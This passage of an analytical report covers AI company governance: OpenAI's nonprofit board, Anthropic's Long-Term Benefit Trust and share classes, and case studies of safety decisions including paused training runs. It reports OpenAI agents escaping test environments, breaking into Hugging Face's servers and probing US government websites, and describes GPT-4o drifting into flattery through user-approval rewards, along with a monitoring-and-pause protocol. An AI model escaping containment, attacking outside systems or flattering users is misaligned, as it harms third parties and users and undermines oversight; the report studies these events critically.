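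Power over releases also has little effect on what happens before a release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 included models that OpenAI was still testing. The committee's authority covers development too, and OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation. The public does not know whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes from test environments, or whether it could have stopped the tests in time.

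The people deciding also had incomplete rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, has two danger levels, High and Critical. High models need adequate safeguards before release, while Critical models, the more dangerous level, also need them during development. The April 2025 version did not specify safeguards for Critical models, but OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached that level. It was still rewriting the policy in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated Astra as its first Critical model because of its hacking ability. Without a standard set in advance, more depended on the judgement of Altman and the committee, at a time when delay was already expensive.

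In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how it complies with Californian and European law. It called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach, which includes practices that go beyond the law. Not For Private Gain objects that the May framework is weaker and mostly covers models that OpenAI releases to outsiders. Breaking the May framework can lead to penalties in California, so the company may have less to fear from breaking the stricter promises found only in the *Preparedness Framework*.

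### Guardians who do too little or too much

Critics usually worry that the guardians of a company's mission will do too little, because investors can withhold money, founders can threaten to leave, and employees who own shares may side with both. Fried and Reiter accept this danger but argue that guardians can also do too much. Nobody can dismiss them, and they have no bonus or share price to measure their success by, so they may harm both investors and their own mission. Fried and Reiter's main example is Ben & Jerry's, an American ice cream company known for its progressive politics.

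When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to give nine of the eleven seats on the Ben & Jerry's board to independent directors, who would choose their own successors and protect the company's social mission and brand. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. Unilever and the board kept their disputes private for about twenty years. By the board's account, Unilever dropped a plan to close a factory in Vermont in 2008 because the directors objected.

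In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the contract of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel. The directors objected to sales in Israeli-occupied territory, and Israeli law did not let the licensee refuse to sell there while selling in Israel. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell securities of Unilever, which owned Ben & Jerry's, and the licensee sued. Unilever settled in June 2022 by giving the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names in Israel and in the occupied territory, where the directors had wanted sales to end.

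Unilever spun off its ice cream business as Magnum in 2025. Magnum introduced term limits that forced out the chair and two other independent directors, and the rest resigned after refusing to sign its code of conduct. The former directors are challenging the changes in court.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. In 2023 the directors nearly destroyed the investors' stake, apparently at least partly for safety reasons. Most of the directors lost their seats, Altman stayed, and Murati and Sutskever later left to start competing companies. OpenAI may have become less safe as a result.

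### How much two failures can show

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies whose guardians can override investors in pursuit of a mission that sharply conflicts with profit. Other companies have powerful trusts or foundations, but these mostly want what investors want. The trust that controls Hershey, the chocolate maker, uses its share of the profits to run a school, and the foundation behind the drug company Novo Nordisk uses its share to fund medical research. Neither case shows how guardians behave when their mission requires a company to give up profit.

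Only Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI have had fully insulated guardians, and both arrangements broke down in public. Ben & Jerry's had operated under its arrangement for 21 years by then, and OpenAI's for-profit arm for more than four. That is two breakdowns in about 25 years of combined operation, or one every 12 or 13 years. With so few cases, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from one every four years to one every hundred. Guardians may also have prevented harm quietly, as Ben & Jerry's directors say they did in Vermont, and outsiders would seldom hear of it.

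The harm to investors is also uncertain. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement, but it had also published disappointing results, and one news report cited by Fried and Reiter blamed rising commodity prices. Another linked the chief executive's departure to a failed bid for part of the drug company GSK. OpenAI's investors came close to losing everything, but the price in the share sale three months later suggests that they recovered quickly. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, but he does not say which.

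The claim that guardians damaged their own mission is strong for Ben & Jerry's, where the directors wanted sales to stop and the sales became permanent. For OpenAI, the claim depends on what would have happened if the directors had not dismissed Altman. Murati and Sutskever had complained about him and might have left anyway, and it is hard to measure whether OpenAI is less safe without them. The directors' motives were also mixed, and Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the board may have dismissed Altman for reasons other than safety.

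In both cases, the guardians overestimated their control and failed. Unilever could give the licensee what it needed without the consent of Ben & Jerry's directors, and OpenAI's staff could leave. Fried and Reiter argue that letting a large majority of investors dismiss guardians reduces the risk to investors but makes guardians less able to protect the public. They say they do not know whether fully insulating OpenAI's guardians from investors is good for society. The same evidence supports giving guardians better information, their own staff and a duty to explain major decisions, so that they use their power more competently and employees have a reason to support them. The better remedy depends on whether guardians' bad judgement or their weakness is the greater danger, which two cases are not enough to show.

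Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI's current directors will act as the board did in 2023, at least in the short run, and think they may be tempted to put profit or growth ahead of the mission. The company presumably chose them to behave differently from their predecessors, and its engineers could still take an abandoned project to a competitor. The Foundation also has a financial reason to favour growth. Its stake was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026, so a pause that reduced OpenAI's value by 10% would cost it about $20 billion, or twenty times the minimum of $1 billion it had planned to spend in a year. The directors may not weigh that loss when they decide a safety question, but they could persuade themselves that a risky model is safe enough.

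Competitors limit what even a determined nonprofit board can achieve. If OpenAI cancelled a dangerous but profitable model, a company without such a board might build it instead. That weakens the case for cancelling a model that others can easily copy. It does less to justify releasing a model with a fault of its own, because a competitor's model might not have the same fault.

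## Anthropic's trust and its power to elect most of the board

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to help balance profit against the company's public purpose. The trustees elect most of Anthropic's directors and have no financial stake in the company, so they would lose nothing if a pause reduced its value. By comparison, the OpenAI Foundation would lose about $20 billion if a pause cut OpenAI's value by 10%. Anthropic's trustees could formally choose a board willing to give up a great deal of revenue for safety. But in practice their power also depends on the founders and employees, who gained special votes of their own when Anthropic went public in November 2026.

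### The trustees and the directors they choose

Under the original design, the trust would elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, and eventually three (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The board now has seven seats, and the trust elects four of them, according to the final prospectus (reported in Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). The trust can generally remove those four directors too.

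The trust has five seats, but one was empty when Anthropic filed the prospectus. Lichtenberg lists the other four trustees. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke is a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security, joined in October 2026.

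Anthropic's filing lists AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise, but none of these four trustees is known mainly for AI safety work. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees who cannot judge a safety test for themselves have to rely on the company or find outside advisers.

Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and they choose new trustees by majority vote. They must notify the board's nominating committee in advance, but shareholders have no say. This protects the trustees from investors, but it may also let three trustees who agree drop a fourth at the end of a term.

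The trust has rarely had a working majority on the board. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had given the trust's directors a majority, but one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. The trust had not replaced him by early October, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, its president. For about five months, the charter then in force allowed Dario Amodei, as chief executive, to break any tie on the board unless he had a conflict of interest, though the trust could have ended this by filling the seat.

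### Five kinds of share

Anthropic has five classes of share, and only two of them entitle the holder to a part of the profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Part of the profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
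| T | The trust, which has a single share | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company that has a single share | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only certain limited matters | No |

The general vote decides shareholder proposals and elects the three directors the trust does not choose. An investor with 1% of the Class A shares has about 0.5% of that vote. If Anthropic issues more Class A shares, each one carries less of the vote, because Class A holders together still have 49.9% and the founders keep 50.1%.

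The founders' extra votes are new and are meant to protect them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The founders lose these votes if fewer than three of them remain in the joint company for 90 days. They can also choose to give them up ten years after the listing, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report.

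Unlike the trustees, the founders have a large financial interest in Anthropic. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. A 20% fall in the share price would cost each of them about $4 billion, though each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares.

### If the trust wants to stop a release

Suppose tests cannot settle whether a new Claude model would help someone make a biological weapon. The founders believe the safeguards are good enough and plan to release the model in three weeks, but the trustees want to wait.

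The trustees cannot simply order a delay. Anthropic's filing gives them no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026), but they can advise the company and choose directors who share their concerns. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's introduction to a Wall Street Journal article, instead describes the trust as able to stop company decisions.

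If all four directors elected by the trust vote to delay a model's release, they outvote the other three. The board can then tell Dario Amodei to hold the model back and dismiss him if he refuses. The founders cannot remove the four directors, because that power belongs to the trust.

Directors have no duty to obey the trustees who elected them, so the trust's position is weaker if one of its own directors disagrees. The trust can freely replace three of its four directors, but not the fourth, known as the "designated" director. According to 凤凰网, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice for this seat, or its attempt to remove the designated director without alleging misconduct. Anthropic's employees then vote on the decision.

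Suppose the designated director sides with the founders, who hold three of the seven seats, so the board votes four to three for release. The trustees try to remove her, but the committee refuses and most employees vote to keep her, so the founders win. This is probably what Mowshowitz means when he writes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

Employees could also reject the trust's candidate when the designated seat is empty. The board might then split three to three, and the founders would win if the chief executive still had the power to break ties after the listing.

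Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, helps decide whether the employees vote. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies when a single holder controls the board. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Amodei on its nominating committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL.

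OpenAI's employees reversed Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023 without a formal vote. Anthropic's employees now have a formal vote on one board seat. Their shares give them a reason to favour a profitable release, but many also worry about the models they are building, so their vote could help either a cautious or an incautious director keep the seat.

The trust might also act too slowly to stop a release. Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI law programme at the University of Texas, told him that he had not seen "any explicit mandate" for executives to defer to the board. If the company released the model in three weeks and the trustees needed four to replace a director, the new director would arrive too late to affect the release.

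The trust therefore wins if its four directors agree and act before the founders release the model. The founders win if they release it before the board intervenes, or if the designated director supports them and the employees keep her in place.

### If the founders want to stop a release

Suppose the founders want to hold a model back for six months, and public shareholders want the revenue. Dario Amodei can delay the model without a shareholder vote. In a vote, the founders would still have a majority even if every other holder of Class A shares opposed him. Anthropic warned investors that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes.

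Shareholders can still sell their shares, which may lower the price and the value of employees' pay. They can also sue, but the business judgment rule and Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation would make such a case hard to win.

Public shareholders would have more influence if the founders disagreed. A majority of the founders decides how their share votes. If three wanted to wait, three wanted to release and one abstained, the share's votes would be split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If 70% of Class A votes favoured release, so would 70% of the total. Shareholders could then elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. A resolution about the model would usually be only advisory.

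The trust's four directors are the only people who could formally overrule the founders when they are united. They might do so if, for example, the model could greatly speed up research on a deadly disease and they thought the delay would lead to deaths. Anthropic's purpose covers the benefits of AI as well as its dangers, so the trust does not always have to take the more cautious side.

If the founders released a dangerous model, they would therefore find it hard to blame shareholders' votes. They could still have financial reasons to release it, including their own shares and Anthropic's bills for computing power.

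### If someone wants to abolish the trust

Before Anthropic published its filing, Fried and Reiter described a "kill switch" that would let a supermajority of investors end the trust's control. Fortune (2026) reports that they thought Anthropic's structure was better than OpenAI's for this reason, although it did not remove the conflict between mission and profit.

Shareholders can still end the trust now that Anthropic is listed, but doing so is very hard. 凤凰网 reports that it requires the approval of 85% of ordinary shareholders, so just over 15% can block it.

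The founders may have almost enough shares to do this themselves. They hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, roughly 10% of the company. If the vote counts every share, they need allies with about another 5%. If it counts only Class A shares, the founders have about 15% of the vote, because that excludes Amazon and Google, which together own 28% of the company, and the 5% that Anthropic has put in its Public Benefit Fund. The founders' share will shrink as they give their shares away, but for now outside investors would struggle to abolish the trust without them.

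This makes the trust almost as secure against investors as OpenAI's nonprofit board is. It also weakens Fried and Reiter's reason for preferring Anthropic's structure, since investors can no longer count on the kill switch if the trustees use their power badly.

The trust can also dissolve itself if the board approves. Since the trust elects most of the board, trustees who wanted to dissolve it would probably get that approval. So a founder who wanted to end the trust would do better to wait for sympathetic trustees than to try to persuade 85% of shareholders. The main protection against this is the judgement of the trustees, who choose their own successors.

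Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the company's public purpose if the trust disappeared. Under the filing, once the founders have left and their special share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving for three years. If the trust were gone too, investors would need two rounds of elections to replace most of the board. Anthropic's reason for such arrangements, as quoted by KSL, is to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

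### Arguments for and against the structure

The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explains that supporters of extra votes for founders think these votes let leaders plan for the long term without worrying about each quarter's share price. This is a good argument when a company may need to delay a dangerous product, because the lost revenue would show in its next accounts. Anthropic told investors that its co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

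The structure also divides power more than Meta's does, since Anthropic's founders control the election of only three directors out of seven.

At most twelve people, seven founders and five trustees, normally choose the entire board of a company worth more than $1 trillion. If they misjudge a danger, or misuse their control over who gets access to the most powerful models, neither shareholders nor the public can vote them out. Index funds and shareholder-rights campaigners have opposed giving founders extra votes at other companies for similar reasons.

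Critics also question how independent the trustees are, because the founders helped to select the first ones. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' involvement could protect Anthropic's mission, or could raise doubts about whether the trustees would stand up to them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the arrangements leave trustees with no financial interest and with enough independence to balance the public's interests with those of shareholders. Even without a financial interest, a trustee can hesitate to oppose people who share her outlook or chose her colleagues.

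Outsiders have been unable to check some of the trust's rules. In October, loops noted that the agreement governing the trust and a separate voting agreement were not public, and that the voting agreement might require the trust to choose directors in certain ways. Anthropic declined to comment on its governance for the Reuters report.

The trust has no public record of opposing Anthropic's management. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from before the filing, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything they disliked. The 85% threshold resolves much of the worry about shareholders, but not whether the trustees would ever act against the founders. The trustees may have agreed with management so far, or settled disagreements in private. They left a board seat empty for months, which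 suggests they were in no hurry to use their majority, although finding a good director can take time.

### What the stock-market listing tested

In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expected the listing to put more pressure on Anthropic's unusual structure. Investors accepted that structure in the sale, paying about $81 billion for Class A shares in the main offering. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, paid another $26 billion for Class N shares, which carry no general vote.

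OpenAI has not yet listed its shares. Fried told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to change their 2025 agreement. Anthropic's sale would make it harder for OpenAI to argue that investors won't buy shares in a company they cannot control.

Investors may have accepted Anthropic's structure because they expect the founders to pursue growth and the trustees not to interfere. The sale did not test what would happen if the directors elected by the trust tried to withhold a model that the founders wanted to release, while competitors were gaining customers and payments for computing power were due. Such a dispute would show whether the trust can restrain the company, but outsiders might never hear about it if the directors settled it in private.

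## Safety decisions at AI companies and the reasons behind them

Outsiders can only judge the safety decisions they hear about, and Anthropic's trustees, for example, may have stopped a dangerous model in private. Several decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic are now public in enough detail to check each one for a known risk, a cheaper or faster option, a recorded reason and an alternative explanation.

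### How ChatGPT became a flatterer

In early 2023 OpenAI hired a company to measure how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told the New York Times that some colleagues did not see why it mattered whether people used what they built (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). The article, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

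That month OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Engineers made many versions, picked the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety, and compared how small groups of users responded to them in an A/B test. The winner was a version staff called HH. Users preferred its answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily.

The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and thought something was wrong with it. It did too much to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April. Users complained immediately, and one showed that ChatGPT had said a café selling soggy cereal had potential. OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

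OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the flattery in a model update partly to a change in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

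Suppose an honest answer about someone's business plan scores 8 out of 10 for quality and 5 for users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If approval counts for a tenth of the total score and quality for the rest, the honest answer scores higher, at 7.7 to 6.3. Raising approval's share to four-tenths puts the flattering answer ahead, at 7.2 to 6.8. Training would then push the model towards flattery even though nobody had asked for it.

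The two accounts differ on how much OpenAI knew before the release. The company wrote that staff had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for a while, but that its testers had not explicitly raised it about this version. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. In both accounts, experienced testers had doubts and managers overruled them because the measurements looked good. OpenAI admitted a week later that this was "the wrong call".

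Delaying the GPT-4o update for a few more weeks of testing would probably have done OpenAI little harm. The company had released five major updates to the model in about a year, so a delay would have postponed some improvements to an existing product. A desperate need for revenue is therefore an unlikely motive, but this also means that a small benefit was enough to outweigh the testers' doubts.

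### What OpenAI chose to measure

OpenAI's explanation is that its tests were too weak. It had no release test for flattery, and the A/B test measured whether people liked HH but not whether it was good for them. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with users who wanted to cause harm. On this view, managers trusted good test results over a colleague's vague impression, a mistake people also make in organisations with no profits at stake.

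Someone still had to decide what to measure. A researcher had described the danger of flattery in 2021, and Anthropic had built a release test for it in 2022. OpenAI had no such test, although it had been counting its users for two years by then. This fits Steven Kerr's point that managers favor objective, visible measures.

Other AI companies have also paid little attention to such harms. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five large companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial use. The paper argues that companies have a financial reason not to study, or at least not to publicise, harm from their own products. But the figure for the universities was only 6%, and academics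 don't have products to protect. Commercial incentives can therefore explain only part of the neglect, unless a lack of company data kept academics from studying these harms much more.

In autumn 2024, OpenAI's safety researchers and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and asked 981 people to use it daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have caused some of the harm, or unhappy people may have turned to the chatbot more often. Either way, the finding gave OpenAI a reason to be careful with any update that increased use, but OpenAI had not yet made this research part of its release process when managers approved the HH update.

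### Safer models and a "Code Orange"

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that also flattered people. Altman publicly acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept GG because it did not want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. This decision is more revealing than the release of HH, because OpenAI now knew about the fault. But GG's better answers benefited users as well as the company.

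The newspaper found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Reporters looked for such cases, so the total doesn't measure how common they were or how many people would have become ill anyway. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI over his death. He died about two weeks before OpenAI released HH, so that version played no part in his death.

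In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less flattering and more willing to challenge delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found it better at recognising mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users complained that it was cold. OpenAI had thus accepted a less appealing product for the sake of safety almost three weeks before Raine's parents sued.

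That October, Turley sent employees an urgent message declaring a "Code Orange". He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo with goals that included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Meanwhile, Altman had announced that OpenAI had reduced the serious mental health risks, so ChatGPT could be more like a friend again and adults could soon have erotic conversations with it.

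OpenAI knew that growth would bring more vulnerable people to ChatGPT. It estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the number of users grew by 5% and the new users showed these signs at the same rate, about 28,000 more people with possible signs would be using ChatGPT, though many of them would have had the symptoms without it.

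A company could pursue a target for daily users through flattery or more accurate answers, since either might bring people back. Someone who asks one question counts the same toward this target as someone who talks for six hours, so staff have less reason to prolong conversations than they would under a target for time spent.

Turley's internal message is good evidence about motive because he wrote it for colleagues at the time. Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack confirmed it. The message shows that executives responded to a safer but less popular model by demanding growth, but not that they told anyone to weaken a safeguard. Turley blamed competition for the urgency.

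### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a four-year effort to control future AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the new "superalignment" team responsible for the work. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products".

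About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that month that it had never received anything close to a fifth, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests. They also said nobody had explained how to calculate the fifth. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth year. Under the last schedule, OpenAI could refuse almost every request in the first year without breaking its promise.

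OpenAI knew the risk, because it had warned of human extinction when it announced the team. It was cheaper to use the chips for products that earned money. No public document records why leaders refused the team's requests for chips, so the evidence comes from former staff and unnamed colleagues who had lost the argument.

One alternative explanation is a shortage of chips. Demand for ChatGPT was growing fast, and every team wanted more chips than it could get. But the promise covered a fixed amount, a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 computing power, so it would have become easier to keep as the total grew. If the total tripled every year, that amount would have been less than 7% of it in 2024 and just over 2% in 2025. Internal politics may have mattered too, since Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023.

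Whatever the mix of causes, the case matches leogao's account of a company where safety research gets resources when it also helps current products. A public promise with no yearly amounts and no one to enforce it did not change that.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without this promise.

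Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a lot about the old policy's strengths and shortcomings and wanted to reinforce what had worked. Firstpost reported that the company gave Business Insider a more direct reason, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

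Whether that reasoning is sound depends on what competitors do during a pause. Suppose Anthropic could build a model with a 1% chance of causing a disaster. If it pauses and a less careful company builds an equally capable model with a 2% chance, the pause doubles the danger. If the pause persuades others to wait, or nobody else can build such a model for a year, it removes the danger for that year. The old promise applied regardless of what competitors would do.

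Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Many now expect it to make some safety efforts, but none that would interfere much with its business plans. Defenders reply that the policy always allowed revisions and had warned that Anthropic might drop important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Some critics say employees had nevertheless encouraged them to treat the promise to pause as firm. Such a promise is useful mainly when pausing is expensive, so one that lapses under competitive pressure gives the public much less protection than it appeared to.

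Anthropic says it replaced the promise because of competition from rivals. This is the best alternative to an explanation based on careers and profit, but the two are hard to separate because a company that falls behind loses both revenue and influence. What replaced the promise can help distinguish them, since a company worried only about less careful rivals could still promise to slow down when it was safely ahead or when others agreed to do the same.

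Anthropic's new policy provides for delaying development only while the company has a significant lead, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). The policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), also includes safety recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. These provisions support the company's explanation, but a company that wanted to protect its revenue would also prefer a promise that applied only when it was ahead.

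Anthropic's new policy replaces the old one's trigger with regular risk reports, some of them reviewed by outsiders. In August 2026 Anthropic concluded in a 186-page report that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards it described, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A written assessment can take account of evidence that a fixed threshold would miss, but it also leaves more to the judgement of people who stand to gain from continuing. Anthropic can also change the policy quickly. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0.

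### Models that companies held back

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for extreme risks, told Axios that the model could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" in software and write programs to exploit them. Opus 4.6, the latest model then on general sale, had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Anthropic therefore knew of a specific danger and chose to earn money from the model more slowly.

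Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much revenue the company gave up by limiting the release. A limited release can also help a business by attracting publicity and large customers and reducing the chance of being sued over a disaster. OpenAI was preparing to restrict a similar model in the same way, so Anthropic did not risk losing all its customers to an unrestricted rival. The decision is still just as useful to the public, but these advantages make it weaker evidence that Anthropic made a sacrifice.

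Some delays resulted from government intervention. In June the White House asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, and a government directive forced Anthropic to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). These cases are evidence against the premise that nothing outside a company restrains it, but they reveal little about what the companies would have done on their own.

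Other unreleased models are experiments. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had a "Model 2", somewhat better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks, and had no plans to release it. The company told Axios that it routinely trains versions it does not intend to sell (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). It was also using Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data. A company can therefore benefit from a model it never releases, so counting every unreleased model as a sacrifice would exaggerate how much companies give up.

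Customers often push for looser safeguards. On 1 September OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, and it limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The same week, Anthropic released updates to its Fable and Mythos models that addressed complaints about cost and refusals of legitimate requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Fixing needless refusals helps users, but customers have little reason to complain when safeguards are too loose, because the harm usually falls on other people.

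### OpenAI's pauses in training

After its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced models from running code or using the internet in its research systems. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had a "Critical" level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

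OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff ran smaller ones to see how the models behaved. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and disclosed the restart four days later.

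OpenAI also made continuous monitoring a condition of some of its work. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it runs and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. Like Google's error budget, this rule can stop work without requiring each manager to value safety above a deadline.

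OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A company interested only in appearing safe would have reason to avoid this continuing expense.

The lost revenue is harder to estimate. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites reports that OpenAI's revenue grew from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second. If new models had produced all of that growth and the pause had delayed it by two weeks, OpenAI would have lost about $150 million in a quarter. That is small next to its second-quarter operating loss of $12.3 billion, so OpenAI could afford a two-week pause. However, the larger run stopped for longer, and Altman said the slowdown would affect later releases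 more than the next one.

OpenAI's pause came while investors were disappointed that the company was growing more slowly than Anthropic, and while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that it did not need to pause. In late July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had described a growing belief that no company could risk slowing down alone. OpenAI's pause, though brief, is difficult to reconcile with the view that rivalry leaves companies no choice.

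Some people online dismissed the pause as marketing or suspected that OpenAI was hiding a disappointing training run, 刘 reports. The detailed engineering changes make it unlikely that the pause was only marketing, but outsiders cannot check whether the run was going well. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the effort was legitimate and that more researchers would have left without it. If he is right, the pause helped OpenAI keep its most valuable staff as well as protect the public. OpenAI also had a business reason to act, because its agents had already attacked another company and it could have faced lawsuits if they did so again.

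Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, welcomed the pause but argued that companies need to give themselves "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard, however long that takes. The two-week pause turned out to be too short. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a secure testing environment again, about three weeks after the large run restarted. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had been insufficient.

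OpenAI paused the training of its latest models again on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites. It said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to need further pauses, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). Lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down, but President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". His position makes it less likely that a White House demand led to this pause or to OpenAI's decision in the same period to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, although public embarrassment could still explain both.

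These decisions are the best evidence in OpenAI's favour. The company knew of a specific danger, could have moved faster by continuing, and published its reasons within weeks. But the decisions followed incidents that were already public or soon would be. A harder test would be whether a company would stop an equally profitable run because of a risk that only its own researchers had noticed.

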